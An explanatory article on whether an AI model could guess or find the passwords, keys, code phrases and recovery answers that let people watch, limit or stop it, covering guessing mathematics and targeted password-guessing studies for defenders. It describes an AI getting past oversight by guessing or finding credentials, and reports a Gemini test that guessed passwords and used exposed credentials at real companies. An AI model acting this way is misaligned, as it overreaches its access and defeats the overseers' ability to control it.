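# Could an AI model guess the passwords and other secrets that protect its oversight?

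## Which secrets protect the oversight of an AI system

People oversee an AI system through ordinary computer accounts. An engineer logs in to a console to see what the system has been doing, a manager approves an action that the system may not take alone, or an administrator cuts off its access to a database. For each of these steps, the person has to prove who they are, usually with a secret. An *oversight secret* is any password, key, code phrase or recovery answer that protects a means of watching, limiting or stopping an AI system.

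People made up some of those secrets, and a capable language model may have a lot of information about those people. Could it use that information to guess the secrets?

An AI model could quite possibly guess some of these secrets. A *human-chosen secret* can be vulnerable because people choose predictably, and knowing the person may help in guessing it. A *random secret* is one that a secure generator drew, with every possible value equally likely, so knowing about its holder doesn't help anyone infer it. Randomness no longer protects the secret if somebody pastes it into a shared document or reads it out to a convincing caller.

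Nobody seems to have published a direct test, in which a capable model tries to guess the real secrets of the people who oversee it. Such a test would be awkward to run, because staff would have to put their live passwords at risk or invent new ones, which they might well choose differently. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from the mathematics of guessing, studies of leaked passwords, audits of real organisations, tests of what language models can infer about a person, research on fraud, and a series of incidents in 2026.

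The question also assumes that the model would try to guess these secrets. Security engineers routinely plan for an opponent without first proving that one exists, and some AI developers now do the same with their own systems. In its 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers an AI that uses its powerful access within an organisation to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions. An *adversarial model*, in this sense, is an AI model that designers assume is trying to defeat its controls. They make this assumption for design purposes, and it does not imply that any particular model is trying to do so.

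### Four kinds of oversight secret

A *credential* is anything a person or program presents to prove who they are or what they are allowed to do. Most of the secrets below are credentials, and all of them have everyday counterparts.

| Kind | Everyday example | Possible use in overseeing an AI system | Usual origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff login | The password to an email account | Opening the console that shows a model's activity | A person chooses it |
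| Machine credential | The token that keeps a phone app logged in | Letting a monitoring program read logs; signing an approved software update | Software generates it at random |
| Code phrase | A word that a family agrees on to catch impostors | Confirming by phone that a request to halt a system is genuine | People choose it |
| Recovery route | A question about a first pet; a call to a help desk | Restoring an administrator's lost access | Mixed |

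NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US standards institute's guideline on logins to government systems, lists eight types of secret in a table. People make up only two of them. One is the password, and the other is the password or PIN that unlocks a device such as a security key. Machines generate or issue the rest, including the one-time codes that a phone displays and the token that keeps a session open after login.

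People choose both website passwords and security key PINs. A password is sent to the website, so anyone who knows it can try it from anywhere. A PIN stays on the user's side and unlocks a stronger secret inside the device, so guessing the PIN is useless without the device.

Machine credentials are the hardest of the four to guess, provided that software generated them. Engineers occasionally make up a password for an automated account, and that credential then belongs with the human-chosen ones. Password managers, which generate and store random passwords, can have a similar weakness. The vault often opens with a master password, and if its owner made that up, someone who guesses it may be able to read every random password inside.

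Code phrases are the least technical of these secrets. The FBI (2025) advises people to agree on a secret word or phrase with family members so that they can verify one another's identity. A team that looks after a critical system could do the same for phone calls during an emergency, though AI developers have little reason to publish whether they do. The phrase has to be easy to remember and say aloud, so people tend to choose ordinary words, and only the person on the other end of the call keeps track of wrong answers.

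Recovery routes exist because people forget passwords and lose phones. Some use random secrets, such as a list of one-time recovery codes that the user prints and stores. The answers to security questions, by contrast, are often facts that relatives and old friends know and that the user may have mentioned in public years ago. Services that follow NIST's guideline must not prompt users for such questions when they choose a password. A help desk is also a recovery route, in which an employee decides whether the caller sounds right and has the right details.

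Account recovery deserves as much attention as login. If an administrator logs in with a strong random key but can regain access by naming a childhood street, anyone who guesses the street can get into the account without the key.

### Guessing against a live system and against a stolen file

How much a guessable secret matters depends on how many guesses someone gets. That number varies enormously because of how computers check passwords.

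A well-built login system stores a *hash* of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a mathematical function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The same password always gives the same output, but the only way to work out the password from the output is to try candidates. When a user logs in, the system hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. The system also mixes a random value, called a *salt*, into each password before hashing it, so two users with the same password have different hashes and an attacker has to guess each one separately.

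*Online guessing* means trying guesses against the live system. The system can count, slow and block attempts because each one goes through it. Limiting the number or speed of failed attempts is called *rate limiting*. NIST allows at most 100 consecutive failures on one account, after which the service must disable that way of logging in. Agencies may set a lower limit. A random six-digit code has a million possible values, so 100 guesses give a guesser a one in ten thousand chance of finding it.

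A hundred guesses can be much more likely to find a human-chosen password than a random one, because the guesser starts with the most likely candidates. Services therefore also keep a *blocklist* of common or previously leaked passwords that they refuse to accept. This rules out the passwords that a guesser would try before the cap on attempts takes effect.

Strict caps on failed login attempts can lock out the rightful user. NIST says it chose a limit of 100 to balance the chance of a lucky guess against the need to recover locked accounts. A locked account is a nuisance in most office software, but it is more serious when the person locked out has to stop an AI system quickly.

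*Offline guessing* begins after somebody has stolen a copy of the stored hashes. The guesser runs the hash function on private hardware and compares the results with the stolen file, so no server counts the attempts. NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, an appendix to the same guideline, says that attackers can now compute many billions of hashes per second, and concludes that passwords which must withstand this have to be orders of magnitude more complex than those which face only online guessing. At a billion guesses per second, a guesser can try every six-digit code in about a thousandth of a second.

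A random secret is strong only if it is long enough for the attack it will face. Its strength depends on its *entropy*, a measure in bits of how unpredictable it is. The short codes that phones display resist guessing because they expire quickly and a live server limits the number of attempts.

Defenders can make offline guessing harder by choosing a deliberately slow hash function, so that each guess takes longer. They can also add a step that uses a secret key, and store the key in protected hardware, apart from the hashes. As long as the key stays secret, NIST considers brute-force attacks on the stolen hashes impractical.

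The security of an oversight password depends not only on its strength but also on where its hash is stored and who, or what, can read that file. A password that is adequate behind a strict cap on guesses may be far too weak if the system under oversight can read the hash.

### What a deployed model may know about its operators

*Side information* is anything a guesser knows about the secret or its chooser before the first guess. *Targeted guessing* uses information about a particular person to guess that person's secret. How much side information a model has depends heavily on where it works.

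Some of it may come from training. Engineers and researchers write blog posts, papers and forum comments, and give talks that others transcribe, and a model trained on much of the public internet may have absorbed some of this. Deployment can add far more, because an AI assistant in an office may read its user's emails, chats and documents. Microsoft says its 365 Copilot can do this, but cannot reach anything its user has no permission to see.

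AI companies use their own models in much the same way. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an internal tool for a data platform with more than 3,500 users. The tool can search the web and draw on Slack (the company's internal chat), Google Docs and the note-taking service Notion. It learns from the codebase how the company produces its data, and it can save corrections to a lasting memory. Its access, too, is limited to what the person asking is permitted to see.

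That rule is sensible, and it limits what one careless employee can expose through an assistant. It does less to protect oversight, because if an overseer uses such an assistant, it may read the overseer's mail and messages.

In August 2026, Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 review a draft of the company's own risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company gave the model access to internal Slack channels, internal documents and the codebase, and the review took 24 minutes. Among other things, the model reported that the decision to raise the company's risk rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Outsiders could not have known that, and a new employee might have taken weeks to learn it.

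Other deployments give the AI much narrower access. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* describes an agent for handling security incidents that has read-only access to production logs without personal data, can use Slack to run the response, and can draft a document afterwards. Such an agent sees how colleagues talk during an incident, but it has no obvious way to learn about anyone's private life.

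An outside criminal typically knows different things from a model at work. Criminals trade lists of passwords leaked from other services, and such a list may contain a *sister password*, which is another password of the same person. This can be very valuable because people reuse and lightly alter their passwords. A model at work would not ordinarily have such a list, but it might know project names, running jokes, who has just got a dog, and how a team names its servers. The deployments above don't show whether this makes up for the missing leak, because they establish what models can read but include no case of a model using that material to make a guess.

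The two also differ in their choice of target. A criminal who wants any account can try thousands of people and keep whichever accounts he gets into. An adversarial model would have to target a few particular people. This is harder when the target is a single careful person, but if any one of twenty employees can approve an action, the protection is only as strong as the weakest of their twenty passwords.

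### Three ways a secret fails

Someone may guess a secret or find it, or its holder may give it away. These call for different defences, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the others, though people tend to use the word "hacked" for all three.

Guessing works only if the secret is predictable enough for the number of tries available. It is the only one of the three in which knowing about whoever chose the secret helps to work out the secret itself, and the only one that a long random secret makes impractical.

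An AI model doesn't need to guess a secret it can find. An *exposed credential* is a working credential left where others can read it, such as in a program's source code or an old chat message. In May 2026, a test of Google's model Gemini spilled over into three real companies. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two, as Sabin reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

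People can also obtain keys without guessing them. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the credential a program uses to call a model. The Next Web reports that the route stayed open for several weeks and that the contractors used models outside their assigned work. Its account doesn't mention guessing, and a longer key would not have prevented the incident.

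*Social engineering* means getting a person to give up a secret or grant access through deception or pressure. One common form is phishing, in which a false message or website collects the user's password. NIST notes that phishing and other social engineering work equally well on complex passwords and simple ones. Sometimes the attacker gets in without the victim revealing a secret. Some login systems used to send a request to the user's phone and ask for a tap on "approve". Attackers triggered repeated requests until the user approved one to make them stop, and NIST no longer accepts this approval method.

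Rules meant to make passwords harder to guess can also make them easier to find. Many services used to require capitals, digits and symbols, and users met these requirements in predictable ways. Somebody who would have chosen "password" chose "Password1" instead, or "Password1!" if a symbol was also required. When the rules did lead to complex passwords, people had more trouble remembering them and were more likely to write them down or store them unsafely. If an overseer keeps such a password in a notes file that the model under oversight can read, the model can get it without guessing.

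## The mathematics of guessing a secret

Suppose a model has 100 tries at an administrator's password before the account locks. Its chance of getting in depends on how the administrator created the password and on what the model has learned about it. One short formula combines both factors and shows where intelligence can and can't help a guesser.

### Success within k guesses

Each possible value of a secret has some probability of being the right one. The best plan is to try the likeliest value first, then the second likeliest, and so on. Let p₁ be the probability of the likeliest value, p₂ that of the next, and so on down to the last of N values. The chance of success within k guesses is then the sum of the k largest probabilities:

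success within k guesses = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

No other choice of k values has a larger total probability. For a random secret, every value has probability 1/N, so the total is k/N. For 100 guesses at a six-digit code, this is one in ten thousand, as in the previous section.

The formula assumes that the guesser knows all the probabilities exactly. Real guessers know the order of likelihood only roughly and waste many of their tries, so they do worse. Skill makes a big difference. *The science of guessing* (Bonneau, 2012) describes two studies of the same set of MySpace passwords, in which the later team was about a hundred times more efficient because it used a better word list. A very capable model might come closer to the best possible order, but it can't do better than the sum the formula gives.

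### Why average entropy can mislead

People usually state the strength of a password as bits of entropy, but there are several kinds of entropy. The best known is *Shannon entropy*, an average over all the possible values:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_N log₂ p_N)

*Min-entropy* depends only on the probability of the most likely value, p₁, and equals −log₂ p₁. If a secret is chosen uniformly at random from N values, its min-entropy and Shannon entropy are both log₂ N, but if a person chooses the secret, its min-entropy can be much lower than its Shannon entropy.

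At an invented company A, software gives each employee a random password from 2²¹ possible values, or about two million. At an invented company B, half the employees use the company's name followed by the year, and the other half have random passwords from 2⁴⁰ values, or about a trillion. The common password contributes 1 bit half of the time and the random ones contribute 41 bits the other half, so the average is 21 bits, the same as at company A.

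| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 21 bits | 21 bits |
| Min-entropy | 21 bits | 1 bit |
| Chance that the first guess is right | 1 in 2.1 million | 1 in 2 |
| Chance of success within 100 guesses | 1 in 21,000 | Just over 1 in 2 |
| Average number of guesses needed | About 1 million | About 275 billion |

A guesser gets into half of company B's accounts on the first attempt, yet the averages alone make it look at least as safe as company A. The last row is the most misleading, because the employees with excellent passwords raise the overall average.

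*An axiomatization of information flow measures* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2019) explains that Shannon entropy measures how many yes-or-no questions a guesser needs on average when each question can be about a whole set of values, such as "does it begin with a letter from A to M?" A login page only lets the guesser test one exact value at a time, so Shannon entropy doesn't measure how hard a password is to guess there.

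Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, worked out how much Shannon entropy does reveal about guessing. He had in mind a codebreaker who has narrowed down the possible keys and must try the rest one at a time. Massey proved that if the entropy H is at least 2 bits, the average number of guesses is at least

¼ × 2ᴴ + 1

For both companies this comes to a little over half a million. He also proved that entropy alone gives no useful upper limit on the average number of guesses. Suppose a secret takes one particular value 99.9% of the time, and otherwise is equally likely to be any of two million others. Its entropy is only about 0.03 bits, yet the average is about 1,000 guesses, because the rare cases take so many.

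A better measure of the average came two years later. Arikan (1996), in *An inequality on guessing and its application to sequential decoding*, studied receivers that reconstruct a noisy message by guessing what the sender transmitted, one possibility at a time. If the receiver has no signal to go on, Arikan's result puts the average number of guesses at no less than

(√p₁ + √p₂ + … + √p_N)² ÷ (1 + ln N)

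The same expression without the division gives an upper bound. For company B, the two bounds are about 19 billion and 550 billion, and the true average of 275 billion lies between them. The squared sum corresponds to a member of the Rényi family of entropies, which also includes Shannon entropy and min-entropy. This entropy predicts the average number of guesses much better than Shannon entropy does, but the average is still the wrong measure if the guesser has only 100 tries.

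### Bonneau's 70 million passwords

Real passwords have the same problem as those of company B. In 2009 a leak exposed 32 million passwords from the gaming site RockYou, the most common of which was 123456. According to Bonneau, more than twenty of the users seem to have had random 128-bit strings as passwords. These users alone raise the average number of guesses for the whole site to at least 2¹⁰⁶.

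Bonneau therefore measured passwords by the success of a guesser who gives up early, and converted the result back into bits:

bits = log₂(k ÷ success within k guesses)

If ten guesses per account open 1% of accounts, the passwords are as weak against ten guesses as secrets chosen at random from a list of 1,000, because 10 / 0.01 = 1,000. This is equivalent to log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

Bonneau worked with Yahoo to collect the data. For 48 hours in May 2011, a program in front of some of the company's login servers recorded hashed passwords from 69.3 million users. The program mixed the same secret random value into each password before hashing, and the experiment's design required destroying that value before the analysis. Bonneau could then count how many people shared a password without being able to recover any passwords.

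The most common password accounted for 1.08% of users, which puts the min-entropy at 6.5 bits. Bonneau's rule of thumb is that passwords are about as hard to guess as 10 random bits for an attacker who tries a few popular guesses on each of many accounts, and about as hard as 20 random bits for one who guesses offline and wants to break half of the accounts. The first figure is lower because that attacker only needs to break into the accounts with weak passwords.

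Bonneau found little sign that people choose much better passwords when more is at stake. Users who had stored a payment card with Yahoo chose the very weakest passwords less often, but their passwords were no stronger than average against offline guessing. These were consumer accounts with very few password rules, and Bonneau notes that a stricter policy might produce much stronger passwords. An engineer who guards a critical system might also take more care than a shopper, though we can't tell from the Yahoo data.

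### Adding what the guesser knows

Side information changes the probabilities. Let y stand for everything the guesser has learned, such as the contents of a mailbox. Each possible secret x then has a new probability P(x | y), its probability given y, and the guesser sorts the list again. Nobody can tell in advance what the mailbox will contain, so the best success rate is an average over the possibilities:

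average success within k guesses = the sum, over every possible y, of P(y) × (the sum of the k largest values of P(x | y))

Suppose a recovery question asks for the name of a pet, and 1,000 names are equally common. A single guess has a 0.1% chance of being right. Now suppose a tenth of the staff have mentioned their pet's name in a channel the model reads, and the channel gives no clue about the others. The average chance across all staff becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 10%. This is about 100 times higher than before, even though the 1,000 names are still equally common.

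Some employees have no protection at all, even though the average is 10%. Alvim and colleagues point out that a pessimist can use the worst case over everything the guesser might see, instead of the average. The worst case seems better for oversight secrets if a single account is enough to approve an action or switch off a log.

Knowing only which group a person belongs to helps an attacker modestly. Bonneau simulated attacks with 1,000 guesses per account, using either the most popular passwords overall or those most popular in a particular group. The gap was largest for Portuguese speakers. The general list opened 5.1% of their accounts, and the list for Portuguese speakers opened 11.1%. Experiments on leaked passwords have found that facts about one individual can help far more.

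Combining several sources can make a password much easier to guess. In *Centralized vs Decentralized Targeted Brute-Force Attacks*, Salamatian, Huleihel and colleagues (2020) studied guessers who each hold a distorted copy of a password, as a stand-in for sister passwords. In one example, they made three copies of "iloveyou" by randomly changing some of its letters, and each copy had at least one wrong letter. They recovered every letter except the second by keeping those on which at least two copies agreed. If the missing letter is lowercase, at most 26 candidates remain.

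They then proved a more general result for two simple kinds of distortion. As passwords grow very long, two guessers who share what they know do better than any fixed number of guessers who work separately. The proof assumes that each character of a password is independent of the others, which is untrue of real passwords, so it doesn't give a success rate for any actual attack. But the result suggests that an assistant with access to email, chat and documents could guess better than several assistants that each see only one of them.

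### Why knowledge is useless against a random secret

Now let the secret be random, with N equally likely values, and let it be independent of everything the guesser knows. The proof that side information doesn't help takes two lines:

1. Because the secret is independent of y, P(x | y) = P(x) = 1/N for every value x and every y.
2. The k largest of these probabilities therefore add up to k/N for every y, so the average over y is also k/N.

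This proof doesn't depend on the guesser's intelligence. A model that has read ten years of the administrator's email has the same chance as a simple program that counts upwards from zero, as long as neither repeats a guess. Thinking harder about the email doesn't help, because the email contains no information about the secret.

A wrong guess doesn't help much, because it rules out only one value and leaves the others equally likely. The guesser would do just as well choosing all k guesses in advance. Wrong guesses would help more if the login page also revealed something else, such as whether the first few characters were right. That would be side information, so the secret would no longer be independent of what the guesser knew.

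The proof needs both of its conditions. In the pet example, all 1,000 names were equally likely, but the secret wasn't independent of the chat channel, because some people had written it there.

### Six random words

A person can make a random but memorable secret by drawing six words from a list of 7,776. The list has that length because five rolls of a die have 7,776 possible outcomes, so anyone with a die can draw the words. There are 7,776⁶ possible phrases, or about 2.2 × 10²³, which is 77.5 bits. This calculation assumes the guesser knows the list and the method, so neither has to be kept secret.

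The table compares such a phrase with random secrets of 20 and 27 bits. The figures for offline guessing use an assumed rate of 10¹² guesses per second, a round number meant to be generous to the attacker.

| Random secret | Possible values | Chance within 100 online guesses | Time to try every value offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1.05 million | 1 in 10,500 | A millionth of a second |
| 27 bits | 134 million | 1 in 1.3 million | About a ten-thousandth of a second |
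| Six random words (77.5 bits) | 2.2 × 10²³ | 1 in 2.2 × 10²¹ | About 7,000 years |

On average, the guesser finds the secret halfway through, which for six words means about 3,500 years.

The two shorter secrets resist online guessing well but offline guessing very poorly. Their strength is close to Bonneau's estimates for real passwords, which were about as hard to guess offline as 20-bit secrets for an attacker who wanted half of the accounts, and as 27-bit secrets for one who wanted three quarters. The online column applies only to random secrets. Human-chosen passwords with the same offline strength are much easier to guess online, where ten guesses open about one account in a hundred.

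A slow hash function helps, but not enough to protect a short secret. If it limits an attacker to 10,000 guesses per second, trying every 20-bit value still takes under two minutes, and every 27-bit value less than four hours. Making the secret longer helps far more. An attacker with a thousand times more computing power could try every six-word phrase in seven years, which is uncomfortably short for a secret that has to last a decade. A seventh word would raise that to about 54,000 years.

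The NIST limit of 100 online guesses applies to consecutive failures, and NIST recommends that services reset the count after the user logs in successfully, so the total over a year can be well above 100. The extra guesses matter for a 20-bit secret but make no practical difference for six random words. For the random codes that services send to a separate device such as a phone, NIST requires a limit on failed attempts only if the code is shorter than 64 bits.

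### Many accounts, one weak password

These figures are for one account. Suppose an organisation has 50 accounts that can each approve an action, and a guesser has an independent 1% chance of getting into each one. The chance that the guesser gets into none of them is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so the chance of getting into at least one is about 39%.

Based on Bonneau's estimate, ten guesses at an ordinary password have about a one percent chance of success. Each account usually has its own limit on failed attempts, so every extra account gives the guesser another set of tries.

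Independence is a strong assumption, because colleagues share habits and may all take their passwords from the same project names. Without it, the chance that a guesser gets into at least one account could be anywhere from 1%, if the guesser always gets into all of them or none, to 50%, if the guesser never gets into more than one. Even the 1% case is not very reassuring, because any break-in then exposes every account.

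To keep the total risk at 1% across 50 independent accounts, each account's risk can be at most about 1 in 5,000. A random secret of at least 20 bits with a strict limit of 100 guesses meets that target. With six random words, the combined risk for all 50 accounts is about 2 in 10²⁰.

### What the mathematics leaves out

The k/N result applies when the secret is truly random, the guesser knows nothing about it, and the guesser can test only one value at a time. In practice, any of these conditions can fail.

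People make copies of secrets, and if the model can read one, y contains the secret and the first guess succeeds. A partial leak can be nearly as bad. If a screenshot shows five words of a six-word passphrase, only 7,776 possibilities remain for the last word, and 100 guesses have a 1.3% chance of finding it.

N is the number of secrets that the generator can actually produce, however long they look. If a faulty program derives each phrase entirely from one of a million starting values, it can produce at most a million different phrases, and an attacker who knows about the fault can ignore all the others. For the same reason, a string that a language model makes up on request may look random but still be fairly predictable.

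People can also make a phrase less random by how they choose it. Drawing ten random phrases and keeping the most memorable one makes some phrases more likely, but none more than ten times as likely as before. This removes at most 3.3 bits of randomness, a small loss for a six-word phrase. Making up six "random" words is much riskier, because nothing limits how predictable they may be.

Finally, the algorithm that checks the secret can be broken. The calculation assumes that an attacker has to try values one by one. Someone who finds a way to reverse the hash function, or to forge a digital signature without the key, could succeed with less work, even if the secret is perfectly random.

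## Guessing studies on leaked passwords

The formula for success within k guesses needs real probabilities, most of which researchers get from stolen data. Criminals break into websites and copy the password databases, many of which end up on the internet. Researchers use these leaked passwords to measure how many a guesser could have found.

*A Survey on Password Guessing* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) traces the research to 1979, when Morris and Thompson described guessing hashed passwords with dictionary words and simple variations on them. Weir and colleagues were later the first to build a guessing method from real passwords, and after that researchers usually worked with leaked datasets. The research also helps defenders. Many websites show a strength meter when a user types a new password, and the meter is accurate only if its designers know which guesses an attacker would make.

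Early password-guessing methods tried the same guesses on everyone. *Beyond Credential Stuffing* (Pal, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) credits Das and colleagues with the first academic study of attacks that start from a person's leaked password. Das and colleagues found that about 43% of users had the same password on different websites.

### How the studies work

A targeted study starts with people whose passwords have leaked from more than one website, usually matched by email address. The researchers hide one password per person and give a statistical model some information about that person, such as their name and birthday or a password they used on another site. The model has learned from other people's passwords how such information relates to what people choose, and it uses this to rank its guesses. The researchers then count how many of the hidden passwords appear among the first 100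 or 1,000 guesses.

The figure of 100 comes from US guidelines, which at the time limited password attempts to 100 in 30 days, according to a Lancaster University press release (2016). But *PointerGuess* (Xiu and Wang, 2024) cites a finding that ten of the most visited websites allowed between 120 and 1,140 attempts per day, so results for 1,000 guesses are also relevant.

The results depend heavily on whether the test includes people who used exactly the same password on both sites, because those passwords can be guessed in one attempt by trying the leaked one. Xiu and Wang gave their model, PointerGuess, one password that each person had used on another site and allowed it 100 guesses. It found 48.30% of ordinary users' passwords when the test included exact reuse, and 25.21% when it didn't. The higher figure is a better guide for a website that accepts leaked passwords, and the lower figure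 for one that blocks them.

Password reuse can be hard to measure. Pal and colleagues worked with a collection of 1.4 billion pairs of email addresses and passwords. Whoever compiled it had removed duplicate pairs, so matching by email address alone showed no exact reuse. When the researchers then merged accounts that had the same username and at least one password in common, the reuse rate rose to about 40%. This is close to earlier estimates, but it is partly a result of the matching method, because the added step merged only accounts that shared a password.

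### What one old password gives away

The best-known result in this field in 2016 came from *Targeted online password guessing*, in which Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested a set of seven mathematical models called TarGuess on ten large datasets of real passwords from Chinese and English-speaking internet users. Given some personal information and a "sister password" (one the same person used for another account), two of the models guessed the passwords of over 73% of ordinary users and over 32% of "security-savvy" users within 100 guesses. Jeff Yan, one of the researchers, said that NIST quickly revised part of its draft guideline in response.

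Pal and colleagues simulated guessing attacks on a website that already blocks leaked passwords, which forces users to pick something else. The guesser knew only one old password per person. Their neural network, pass2path, got into over 16% of accounts in under 1,000 guesses, about three times as many as the best method that uses no information about the individual user.

They also ran a simulation without the block, in which pass2path got into more than 48% of accounts. Most of these accounts reused the leaked password unchanged, since trying only that password worked about 40% of the time. The hundreds of variants tried next added about eight percentage points. *PassREfinder-FL* argues that criminals who attack accounts in bulk may therefore prefer to try only the leaked password on each account, because variants take far more login attempts. An adversarial model with only a few targets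 would have more reason to try the variants too.

A password made by slightly changing an old one can look strong when it isn't. Pal and colleagues give an example of a 13-character password that a widely used strength meter rated as needing about a trillion guesses. A guesser who knew a similar password from a leak would need fewer than five. The meter had no access to the leaked password, so its estimate counted the reused part as new.

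A person's password is easier to guess when more of their old ones are known. When pass2path had two or more of them for each person, it got into 23% of accounts instead of about 16%. Similarly, Xiu and Wang found that a version of PointerGuess that uses several old passwords succeeded 31% more often than the original. Somebody who has made small changes to the same password for ten years may have left quite a few old passwords to guess from.

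The next model, KNNGuess, was designed for people who change their passwords more thoroughly. Li and Wang (2026), in *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors*, point out that two passwords can share few letters and still follow the same idea, such as combining an animal with a number. Earlier models had mostly learned from pairs that looked alike. Li and Wang tested KNNGuess on 12 datasets totaling 4.8 billion passwords. Given one old password that differed from the hidden one, KNNGuess found 25.40% of ordinary users' passwords and 10.26% of security-savvy users' passwords within 100 guesses.

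These figures are almost the same as PointerGuess's for ordinary users and lower for security-savvy ones, but they aren't directly comparable because the two papers used different tests. When Li and Wang compared their model with PointerGuess and another recent model on the same data, theirs succeeded about 18% more often on average. The drop from TarGuess's 73% is also misleading, because the later models had no personal information and the tests left out the easiest passwords.

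Knowing the person helps less as the number of guesses grows. With ten guesses, pass2path got into about 10% of accounts, compared with 1.6% for an untargeted method. Pal and colleagues estimate that the untargeted method does better once the number of guesses reaches about 100,000, and they expect targeted guessing to be of limited use offline. Knowledge of an administrator would therefore help a model most at a live login page, where it has few tries. If it had stolen the password hashes, computing power would matter more.

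### Tests on real university accounts

A simulation can only use leaked passwords, so Pal and colleagues worked with Cornell University's IT security office to test their guesses on real accounts. They found 15,776 accounts whose owners had chosen their own password and whose email addresses appeared in the leaked collection. Cornell required passwords to have at least eight characters of at least three types, such as capitals and digits, and used an outside service to help prevent people from reusing leaked passwords.

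| Guessing method | Success within 10 guesses | Within 100 | Within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular passwords, the same for everyone | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| TarGuess | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| pass2path | 3.3% | 6.0% | 8.4% |

The best method got into about half as many accounts as in the simulation. Pal and colleagues suspect that people at Cornell choose passwords differently from the people in the leaks, and that their model fit the leaked data a little too closely. TarGuess did much worse, partly because the researchers had no simple way to make its guesses follow Cornell's password rules, whereas they had retrained pass2path to follow them.

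The defences had clearly helped. Trying popular passwords was almost useless, and only 22 accounts still used the exact leaked password. Even so, pass2path could get into more than 1,300 accounts. The researchers reported the vulnerable accounts to the IT security office, but warned that forcing people to change their passwords wouldn't necessarily help, as many might choose another variant.

The rate was much higher at another university, the University of Chicago. In *A Two-Decade Retrospective Analysis of a University's Vulnerability to Attacks*, Nisenoff, Golla and colleagues (2023) studied twenty years of accounts there. They searched for the university's usernames in breaches of hundreds of websites, and tried both the leaked passwords and altered versions. They guessed a password for 32.0% of the accounts whose university email address appeared in a breach. When only the username matched,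 so the leaked password might have belonged to someone else, the rate was 6.5%.

The difference from Cornell is less surprising given that the Chicago study covered two decades and counted exact reuse, which Cornell had almost eliminated. According to *Measuring the Risk Password Reuse Poses for a University*, a 2025 PasswordsCon talk on the Chicago study, passwords that appeared unchanged in a breach were almost four times as likely to be exploited as altered ones. Many of the reused passwords stayed active for years.

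Length requirements can also discourage reuse. Help Net Security's *Stringent password rules lower risk of personal data breaches* describes a comparison of 22 universities by researchers at Indiana University, which requires passwords of at least 15 characters. They concluded that this rule deterred 99.98% of its users from reusing their passwords elsewhere, while reuse at universities with fewer requirements might be as high as 40%. The researchers compared leaked passwords with each university's rules, and few people choose 15 characters for an ordinary website. This is good evidence against exact reuse, but people may still have lengthened an old password until the university accepted it.

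### Personal facts without an old password

An AI model at work would not normally have a list of leaked passwords, so the studies that rely only on personal facts are closer to its situation. The most relevant is *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models* (Zou, An and Wang, 2025). It presents PassLLM, which was made by further training existing language models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, on leaked passwords. Given only personal information, PassLLM guessed between 12.54% and 31.63% of ordinary users' passwords within 100 guesses, depending on the dataset.

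This was 15% to 46% more than the best earlier method. The earlier method must therefore have been quite good already, succeeding roughly 10% of the time on the hardest dataset and up to about a quarter of the time on the easiest. Wang and colleagues had made a larger improvement in 2016 with TarGuess. The part of it that uses only personal information succeeded 46% more often than its best predecessor against ordinary users, and 142% more often against security-savvy ones.

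An old password generally helps an attacker guess a person's other passwords more than a set of biographical facts does. Pal and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, treat a person's previous passwords as the strongest influence on their other passwords. But the advantage comes largely from exact reuse. PointerGuess guessed 48% of ordinary users' passwords from another password belonging to the same person, but 25% when exact reuse was excluded. The lower figure is within PassLLM's range for personal facts alone. The comparison is rough because the studies used different datasets, but it suggests that blocking leaked passwords removes much of the advantage of having an old one.

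The two kinds of information work well together, as TarGuess's 73% indicates. *MDIGuess* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combined old passwords, personal information and general lists of leaked passwords in a single model. Across eight scenarios, it found 35.14% of passwords on average within 1,000 guesses, about 44% more than four earlier models. Usernames, names and birthdays all helped in a test with plenty of personal information. The average is less than half of TarGuess's 2016 figure, despite ten times as many guesses, which again shows how much results depend on the dataset.

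These are the sort of facts that people type into a registration form. The studies didn't test the more personal details that a model might pick up from an administrator's mail. Some of those details would probably help, but a mailbox also contains thousands of facts unrelated to any password, and a guesser with 100 tries would have to pick out the useful ones.

The model might also come across an old password. Suppose an engineer once posted the password of a test account in a chat channel, and the team has since deleted the account. Nobody bothers to remove the message because the password no longer opens anything. If the engineer made up the oversight console's password in the same way, the model has a sister password without ever seeing a leak.

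### Ordinary users and security-savvy users

The people who oversee AI systems probably know more about security than the average shopper. Several studies report separate results for users the researchers regard as security-savvy. The table shows success within 100 guesses.

| Model | What the guesser had | Ordinary users | Security-savvy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| TarGuess (2016) | A sister password and personal information | Over 73% | Over 32% |
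| PointerGuess (2024) | A sister password, exact reuse included | 48.30% | 28.42% |
| PointerGuess (2024) | A sister password, exact reuse excluded | 25.21% | 12.34% |
| KNNGuess (2026) | A sister password, exact reuse excluded | 25.40% | 10.26% |

Security-savvy users were roughly half as likely to have their password guessed, a real but not large benefit by the standards of password security. By Bonneau's conversion, an ordinary user's password was about as good against 100 guesses by KNNGuess as a random choice from a list of 400, and a security-savvy user's was about as good as a random choice from a list of 1,000. By comparison, adding one random word from the 7,776-word list to a passphrase would make it thousands of times harder to guess.

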